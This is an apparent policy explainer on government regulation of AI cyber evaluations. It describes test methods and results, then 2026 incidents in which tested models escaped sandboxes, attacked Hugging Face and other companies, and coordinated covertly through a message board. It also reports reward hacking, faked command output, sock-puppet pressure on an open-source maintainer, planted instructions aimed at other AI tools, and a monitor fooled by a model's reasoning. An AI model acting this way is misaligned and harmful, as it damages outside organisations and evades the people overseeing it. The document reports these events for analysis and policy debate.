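# Government policy on AI cyber evaluations: whether to require them and how to regulate the way they are run

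## What a cyber evaluation is and what its results decide

A cyber evaluation tests how well an artificial intelligence (AI) model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Most evaluations test frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The evaluator, whoever runs the test, may be the developer that trained the model, a contractor, a non-profit or a government body such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which publishes some of the fullest results. In 2024 the best models could barely complete beginners' exercises. By April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a model could carry out attacks on vulnerable networks that would take human professionals days.

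Governments have an interest in cyber evaluations because the scores are important public evidence of what a hacker could do with a model, and because the tests themselves can cause trouble. Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Governments therefore have to decide whether the law should require these tests and what rules should bind the people who run them. Much of the argument over both questions depends on how the tests work.

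### The kinds of test

The most common kind of cyber evaluation is the capture-the-flag task, which evaluators borrowed from competitions between human hackers. The model must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". A correct flag is good evidence that the break-in worked, and a computer can check it. AISI has used a suite of 95 such tasks at four levels of difficulty. The Decoder reported that the harder ones cover reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), memory flaws, attacks on cryptography and the unpacking of disguised malware. Task sets like these become less useful as models improve. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed every task in CyBench, a widely used public set.

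Exploit benchmarks use real software as the target. An exploit is code or input that uses a flaw to gain some control over a system. According to the security vendor MindFort, ExploitBench contains 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and the model has to make real versions of Chrome run code that the model chooses. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but the flaws are old, and a model's training data may have included discussions of them. The score fell to 39% on a version of the benchmark without historical flaws, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

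Some evaluators test models on real products without planting flaws in them. In a suite called FrontierCyber, the testing firm Irregular gives models current, off-the-shelf software and hardware and an objective whose completion the firm can verify. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. While working on the challenges, GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker), including one in a widely deployed database system and one in a common browser's JavaScript engine. Irregular is reporting them to the makers and withholding the details. A test like this produces usable methods of attack even if the model never leaves the test environment.

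A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to chain many steps together. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute began building ranges because capture-the-flag tasks were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented the monitoring that defenders do. A model's score depends heavily on the choice of test. Irregular's figures for GPT-6 Astra are 100% on short network-attack tasks, 59% on multi-stage scenarios, and 38% on the real products in FrontierCyber.

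### One run, from prompt to score

For a run on one of AISI's ranges, the evaluator builds the target network and places the model's working machine in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer that keeps the model away from the evaluator's own systems. A program called a scaffold passes the model's commands to that machine and returns the output. The prompt sets a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data. In a careful set-up, it also states the scope, which is the systems the model may attack and the methods it may use.

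From there the model works alone. It might scan the network, read the result, try a password it has found, fail, and look for another way in. The run ends when the model reaches the goal or uses up its budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed Mythos Preview up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at a harder capture-the-flag task and 100 million for each attempt at a range. Because a model can succeed on one run and fail on the next, the evaluator repeats the run, typically five or ten times. The score on a capture-the-flag task is the share of successful runs. On a range, AISI also counts how many steps of the attack the model completed.

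A score therefore describes a model with a particular scaffold and token budget. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit. AISI deliberately sets a low budget in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which compares models by their "time horizon", the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, that a model completes with a given reliability. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview later completed all six of the suite's longest tasks, each of eight hours or more, on every attempt.

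### Why evaluators switch safeguards off

Developers train frontier models to refuse harmful requests and add filters, often called classifiers, that block what the training misses. In a test with reduced safeguards, the evaluator runs the model with the cyber filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* on its July 2026 test explains that the aim is to measure a model's maximum capability. AISI can run such tests because developers trust it with special access.

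That number is useful because a low score with the filters on could mean either that the model is unable to attack the network or that it declined to, and these call for different responses. If the model declined, safety depends on how reliably it refuses. In OpenAI's test of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker whose request fails can rephrase it and try again. Someone who stole the model could run it without the external filters. OpenAI also offers approved security users a version with fewer refusals through a programme called Daybreak. Testing with the safeguards on is still worth doing because it shows how well they limit misuse through ordinary users' access, but it doesn't show what the model can do without them.

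The argument for internet access is similar but weaker. AISI gave the models it tested internet access because human attackers look things up and download tools. But it has since obtained its most striking result with internet access turned off throughout, and it now requires evaluators to justify access that its cyber ranges once had by default.

Even with safeguards off, a test finds a lower limit on what the model can do, because the model might do more with a bigger budget or a better scaffold.

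### A worked example: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. One of AISI's two main findings was that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, averaged over five runs per task. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. The 73% figure does not directly measure the share of real systems the model could break into, because each task isolates a particular skill.

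The other finding came from The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that runs from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The Decoder reported that the network has four subnets and about 20 hosts, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. TechInformed noted in its account of a subsequent test that later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model that stops at step 22 probably has more work left than the ten remaining steps suggest.

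Ten attempts is a small sample. If the runs are independent, three successes give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the true success rate. Because software can try again, a true rate of 30% would give it about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once in five attempts. On a real network, though, failed attempts might alert someone. The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the attacker started with access to the network. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems that an attacker has already entered.

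The results moved quickly after that:

| Model | Range | Complete attacks | AISI's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | December 2026 |
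| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs | December 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | December 2026 |

The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, given the sample sizes. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems, is harder to attribute to luck because no model had completed it before. Anthropic used the same product name for both versions.

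Zero Energy, by contrast, imitates the network of a fictional company with sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the builders left no deliberate way in. AISI worked on it for five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

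Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test's flaws. A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they started roughly where an intruder with a foothold would. The network had automated controls but no security team watching it. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no real users. These flaws seriously limit what the results can show about live companies. They do little to explain the improvement between models, because GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time on the same range.

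### What the results decide

A score has no consequences until someone chooses a threshold and judges whether the model has crossed it. Developers now do much of this themselves. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the top "Critical" tier for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. It can find zero-days of every severity and write working exploits for them, without human help, in many hardened real-world critical systems, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

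AISI considers that Zero Energy supports a Critical rating for both Astra models by the second route. Irregular's results are more relevant to the first route, on which GPT-6 Astra did less well. It solved none of the hardest challenges, and its abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. The two findings are compatible because either route is enough for the rating. But how to interpret them depends a good deal on what "hardened" means, and in AISI's range it described a network with no active defenders.

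The rating then helps determine the safeguards. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on higher-risk cyber help and extra vetting for customers who want broader access. AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI published its system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests, on 17 November, four days after AISI's testing ended. AISI's findings became public on 1 December, after the launch.

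Companies can make different release decisions about models with similar scores. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a limited group of defensive partners under an initiative called Project Glasswing (Airbus Protect, 2026). Partners get early access so that they can strengthen their defences before attackers have a comparable model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 generally, although it scored 71.4% on AISI's expert tasks, slightly higher than Mythos Preview in the comparison that The Decoder published. The decisions differed because the companies judged the risk and their own safeguards differently.

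Governments also use the results to warn everyone else. On the day AISI published the Zero Energy findings, the NCSC issued *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency told organisations to disconnect whatever systems they could from the internet, patch the rest within hours, and treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, but cautioned that the test did not prove the models could reliably break into any hardened organisation. It also expected open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to gain similar abilities during 2027.

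### Two policy questions

A mandate would make cyber evaluations a legal duty, with a penalty for failing to carry them out. The case for a mandate depends on whether developers would otherwise skip the tests or do them badly, and whether better information would change what they release. Rules on conduct would apply to anyone who runs a test, for whatever reason. They would cover containment (the technical barriers that keep a model away from outside systems), scope, internet access, monitoring, and the duty to tell people when something goes wrong. The case for these rules depends on how much harm a test can do, and a badly contained model is as dangerous in a voluntary test as in a required one.

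A government could therefore regulate how evaluations are run without requiring them, just as the law regulates how private firms store explosives without requiring any firm to store them. It could also require evaluations and leave the way they are run unregulated, but it would then be ordering companies to run more models with their filters off, including some companies with little practice at containing such a model.

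AISI's experience shows that whether to require evaluations and how to regulate the way they are run are largely separate questions. After its July test went beyond its remit, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that most evaluation activity could resume, with tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a reassessment of how it designs its tests. AISI changed how it tests but still held that frontier models need testing. The Zero Energy runs came afterwards, so stricter conduct did not prevent an informative result.

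In practice, the answers affect each other. A mandate would mean more runs and more chances for an accident. Strict rules on conduct make each run more expensive, so some evaluators might test less where testing is voluntary. A law that made every release wait for a government test would need a provision for when the government's evaluator has suspended its most dangerous work, as AISI had that summer.

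## How tests reached real systems in 2026

The incidents of 2026 are the main public evidence of how much harm a cyber evaluation can do. Models acted against outside people or organisations, usually while trying to retrieve a flag. The earliest known case dates from January, but the public didn't learn of any until July.

The models reached the outside world in three ways. OpenAI's models broke through a technical barrier and then attacked the company Hugging Face. Irregular left an internet connection open by mistake, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta used it. AISI gave its models internet access on purpose.

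### A broken barrier: OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for download. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, a model must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a flag. OpenAI had switched off its cyber filters and ran each agent (a copy of a model that works through a task with software tools) in a sandbox without direct internet access. Agents could still install software through Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's own network that could reach the internet.

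On 8 July, agents began exploiting Artifactory to get online, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. Two days later, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials already exposed in a public dataset. Agents combined the credentials with unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems, and on 11 July they ran commands on its servers. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in a single container to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

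The agents ran code on 41 of the workers behind Hugging Face's dataset service, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained production credentials and a limited amount of internal data, some of which they copied into public datasets. They took over an application that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal and used it as a base for the attack. They attacked OpenAI's network too, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

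An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to that model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, carried out the investigation with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages through Artifactory, mostly by creating folders with the text in their names. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

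In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken in to obtain the test's solutions. METR concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym, which led them to expect a second check on whether a model had used the specified flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no second check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks.

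Both investigations trace the behaviour partly to tasks the agents could not solve. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR reports that ExploitGym's creators think 30–40% of the targets may be impossible to exploit through the specified flaw. An agent stuck on such a task, with a budget that let it run for days, kept looking for other routes, and Artifactory was one of the few tools it could reach. OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board.

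OpenAI also found a likely cause in its training. In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It used a flaw in the exercise to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as its designers intended. Agents also probed systems outside their task more often as one of the training runs behind the internal model progressed. That pattern fits with training having rewarded the habit, although it doesn't show how much the habit contributed to the attack.

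METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack started, and found that over 90% joined in. In their written reasoning, the agents often described the attack as unethical and outside their task, but gave weight to helping the other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused over "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and then carried on when another agent posted "GO". A few agents refused, including one that wrote "clearly unethical. We won't."

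METR's findings about the agents' reasoning are less certain than its figures suggest. The team had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, do much of the reading. METR warned that the model's summaries might be too charitable to the agents. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also faked the recorded output of some commands. The fakes that METR found were small experiments, and the agents' reasoning about them was about the automated scorer, not human reviewers.

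### The warnings OpenAI missed

The behaviour began two months before the attack, in training, where a rule that covered only evaluations would not have applied. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, and at about that time an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access. Agents in another training run used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face, although OpenAI found no link between that episode and the July attack.

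On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory to pass messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory the day before, and they kept using it until 4 July, when the volume of their activity took it out of service.

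The outage led to a proper security investigation, and on 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over Artifactory and shut the system down. OpenAI blocked the flaw they had used, rebuilt the system and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents found another way out the next day. The rebuild had happened to wipe the message board, but the people leading the response did not understand that the agents had been communicating or why that mattered.

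OpenAI accepts that some of these signals should have prompted an earlier response. It already used software to check models' written reasoning for signs of trouble on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on this evaluation. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate deserves some caution because OpenAI improved the software with hindsight. METR's remit did not cover the events of May or OpenAI's response, so the account of the missed warnings comes only from OpenAI.

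### An open connection: Irregular's test environments

Irregular builds tests for several developers and helps run them. In the capture-the-flag exercises at issue, the prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, attributes this mismatch to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Neither company noticed it until Anthropic reviewed its records after OpenAI's disclosure. The prompts also did not specify which systems were in scope. Anthropic reported three incidents in July and a fourth in September.

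The fourth incident happened first, in January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic's preliminary view is that this incident was no more severe than the others, but Anthropic has not studied it as closely.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the exercise's fictional target. The model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to Anthropic's September account, it also deleted records. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the company was real, but continued the attack.

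Claude Mythos 5 caused the most widespread intrusion. In the exercise, it found instructions for a fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. The model then published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email address to register an account, and it looked for money, including cryptocurrency, to pay for a phone number so it could get one. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.

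An internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, scanned about 9,000 targets when it could not reach the target in its exercise. It broke into one company's application using well-known methods and stopped after concluding that the system was real.

Other developers had similar cases. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models had broken into a real website whose address matched that of a fictional target, then found and used credentials to operate the site. The next day Meta confirmed that a model had exploited a flaw in an outside service. According to The Information, as cited by Pardesi, Sultan and Dey for Reuters, the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and had altered an unnamed company's internal systems. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

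Google's case happened in May but became public only in September. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that a Gemini model got into the systems of three companies. It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Google's vice-president of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said the model stopped each time it realised the company was real. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that the model retrieved no information.

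These cases cannot be added up to give a reliable total, because the same company could appear in more than one developer's account. Irregular has described the cases as products of the same underlying problem, and both Anthropic and OpenAI describe a fictional name that matched a real address. In August, The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* noted that Irregular had given no overall count, only terms such as "several" and "a handful".

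Irregular's account of the name clash is also unclear. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the firm attributed the clash to "human oversight". But it also argued that the real address was not widely known, and noted that someone can register a matching address after a test has been designed. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that these explanations imply, respectively, a failure of process, an unavoidable limitation and an accident of timing. The differences matter because rechecking old tests would catch a newly registered address but would not make up for a careless first check.

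### Access on purpose: AISI's test

AISI's incident took place between 25 and 28 July, during a test that compared two cyber ranges. The test ran seven models a total of 122 times, with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters off. AISI found 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of those runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed a malicious change to an open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press for approval. SC Media reported that when an outsider warned the maintainer about the code, the agent used a false account to try to discredit the outsider. It also edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. The agent also sent other people messages and files, some containing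 harmful code, and planted instructions where other companies' AI coding tools might read them.

GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were less serious. It used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, and registered accounts with outside network services. It also made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet, but the set-up did not work. AISI found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because a person was alert.

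No model broke out of AISI's sandbox, but AISI had not expected the agents to use their internet access against people. The prompt named the networks the agents could attack and listed some systems as off limits, but gave no rules for using the internet. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not finish the task without exceeding its scope. AISI saw similar behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed, so the error is not the full explanation. AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

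### How often it happened

AISI and Anthropic have published the figures that come closest to rates:

| Runs examined | What counted | Runs with an incident | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, all seven models | Any action outside the test's scope | 10 of 122 | 8.2% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | Same | 9 of 43 | 20.9% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Same | 1 of 35 | 2.9% |
| AISI, the other five models | Same | 0 of 44 | 0% |
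| Anthropic, July review | Unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems | 6 of 141,006 | 0.004% |

Comparing these figures is of very little use, even though Mythos 5's record in AISI's test appears about 5,000 times worse than Claude's record in Anthropic's review. All of AISI's runs had open internet access, while Anthropic's denominator consists of runs in which it thought Claude could have obtained access, and many of those agents may never have found a connection. AISI's test was also hard, and its prompts were sometimes wrong.

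The two organisations also counted different things. AISI included failed attempts and minor breaches, such as registering an account with an outside service, while Anthropic counted only successful intrusions. AISI's most serious attempts failed, so many of its ten runs might not have met Anthropic's definition.

AISI's runs were not independent either. One agent left messages, accounts and other material on GitHub for agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. So although nine of the 43 runs went out of bounds, a fresh run of Mythos 5 on a clean system would not necessarily have a one-in-five chance of doing so.

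Another problem with Anthropic's figure is that the company's first search missed some transcripts, including those from the January incident. The seventh run, which came from that incident, therefore cannot be added to the other six without changing the denominator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Dividing seven by 481 million would give a low but meaningless rate, because the larger set includes training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking.

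OpenAI has not published enough to calculate what share of its agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR reported that about 700 did, but OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents it had started. Irregular has given even less precise figures. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* describes a small number of attacks among thousands of tests.

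Anthropic's later experiments show that the rate depends strongly on the situation. In a simulated capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. A policymaker would learn more about the danger of these tests from the rate in badly designed exercises than from an average over every test a company has run.

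### Anthropic's two explanations

In July Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model, and alignment is the degree to which a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Anthropic reasoned that Claude had been told in the prompt that there was no internet, so it took the real systems it found to be part of the exercise. Cyber ranges often include realistic details, so a convincing target would not have proved that the prompt was wrong. Anthropic also took some comfort from the fact that the most recent of the three models it had examined, an internal research model, stopped when it recognised that its target was real.

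By September Anthropic had changed its mind, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. The faults it now identified in the models were "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and "recklessness", a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when that could cause harm.

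The main evidence came from replays of the incidents, in which Anthropic restarted a model from a point in the original transcript, changed what it could see and watched what it did next. When the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not change much. It stopped only when the evidence that the internet was real was unambiguous. If the model had attacked because it mistakenly believed the internet was not real, weakening that belief should have had more effect.

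In another experiment, separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the results of individual commands without the events that led up to them. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. In the original run, the model noted early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks were set to 2026. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found only weak signs that its stated confidence differed from its internal state.

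The faults varied between models. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise permitted the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. That suggests a clear statement of scope might have prevented some of the damage. The internal model's decision to stop was less reassuring than it had seemed in July, because the model continued the attack in most replays.

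Anthropic could not find a single root cause in its training, but it found that biased reasoning can mislead the tools meant to catch it. When the company ran a new monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor raised no alarm because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

Anthropic still maintains that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. It also found no attempt by Claude to hide its actions or coordinate with other agents, which distinguishes these incidents from the Hugging Face case and AISI's test.

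### Human choices and model behaviour

There is a good case for putting most of the blame on people. Irregular left a connection open, Anthropic did not check it, and the January intrusion went unnoticed for about seven months. The models came from four different developers, so the environment is the obvious common factor. OpenAI ran a test with more than a hundred tasks its models had never solved, and restarted it two days after discovering that agents had taken over part of its network. AISI combined open internet access with faulty prompts and had no live monitoring designed for the test.

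Instructions and ordinary safeguards also affect how readily models attack infrastructure. In an evaluation that OpenAI created after the incident, its models' tendency to do so during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. Much of the dangerous behaviour therefore depended on how people had chosen to configure the models for the test.

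One reason to blame the models is that they behaved differently under similar conditions. Five of the seven models in AISI's test stayed within bounds in all 44 of their runs, and the newer Claude models did better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulated exercise. AISI's comparison is not conclusive, since a less capable model may stay within bounds only because it can't get out of them. But poor instructions cannot fully explain the behaviour. ExploitGym's prompt included an instruction to use only the specified flaw, and many agents acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task before they joined in. A vague brief also wouldn't excuse a human tester who invented several people to pressure a stranger into accepting malicious code.

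Blaming the models ultimately means blaming their developers, who decide what training rewards. Evaluators control the network, the prompt and the monitoring, while developers control how the model tends to behave when those fail. In Irregular's tests, the evaluator could have prevented every known intrusion by closing the connection. In the Hugging Face case, the agents created a connection themselves by exploiting a flaw that neither OpenAI nor Artifactory's maker knew about. An evaluator testing a model that capable has to plan for it to attack the test environment as well as the target.

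## What governments require and request today

European Union law requires developers of the most powerful AI models to evaluate them for dangers including cyberattacks. The US federal government and the UK ask developers to volunteer their models for testing. California and New York require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, while China's testing rules mostly concern forbidden content. Very little of this policy covers how to run the tests themselves safely.

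### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about five weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An earlier draft asked for 90 days of government access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), reduced this to at most 30 days.

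The process in section 3 starts with a classified test of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities", which officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber defence agency, CISA, had 60 days to develop. They also had to choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Only cyber ability counts, so a model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking would not qualify.

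The director of the NSA then decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and the defence department. The NSA both spies on foreign communications and defends government networks, and this double role has attracted criticism. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will cross a classified threshold. The criteria also don't go through the public comment process that federal standards usually do. Agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

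A developer that chooses to take part can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these organisations, which get the model early to strengthen their defences. This may be well before the public gets it. Thirty days is enough to run existing tests, since AISI spent only four days on GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It is much too short to build a new test on the scale of Zero Energy, which took AISI five months.

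Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't use the order as a legal basis for making developers get permission before a release. But the clause does not prevent Congress from passing such a requirement or change agencies' powers under other laws.

The order contains no procedure for responding to a bad result. A model that crosses the threshold is labeled, and its developer is invited to cooperate. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues found no penalty for staying out, but warned that companies that did so might be less likely to win government contracts or be chosen as trusted partners. Ropes & Gray expected that broad participation could turn the voluntary terms into a standard that companies feel obliged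 to meet.

The government has also acted outside the order when a model's cyber abilities worried it. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the White House had asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos. In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) went further, referring to the administration "requiring Anthropic to suspend access" to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. So a developer whose model is very good at hacking can face serious consequences in the United States that the order doesn't specify.

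The Congressional Research Service said the voluntary process could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short. It also noted that the order relies on existing budgets, and it left open which organisations should do the technical work of building the benchmark. Bills before Congress would make some evaluations compulsory.

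### The unpublished testing framework

On 3 August a White House official said the administration had finalised its voluntary AI safety tests. The announcement came days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. The official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

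Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia discussed the framework at the White House the next day and agreed to it. The administration did not plan to publish it, so most of what the public knows comes from people familiar with the briefing. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Nolan's source said that neither term had a clear definition. Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework.

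Officials reportedly told companies to submit models that were as close as possible to launch. A late test measures something close to the product that people will use. But it comes after the developer has trained the model and probably run its own hacking tests on it, so it would not have prevented the accidents of that summer. A model that stays inside the company, such as the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, might also never be tested.

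During the review, the government would reportedly hold the model in a high-security environment and log access in detail. Axios reported that employees' access would also be limited. Nolan took this to mean that a developer's own staff might be unable to use the model freely while officials tested it. That would significantly restrict a company that relies on its newest model for research, and might deter it from volunteering.

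On 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The 28 organisations that signed it ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to the free-market Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that some parts might need to stay secret, but argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework was still unpublished.

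It is not clear how many developers take part. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director did not name the participating companies. Without a list of participants or published results, outsiders can't tell whether a developer skipped the review or went through it.

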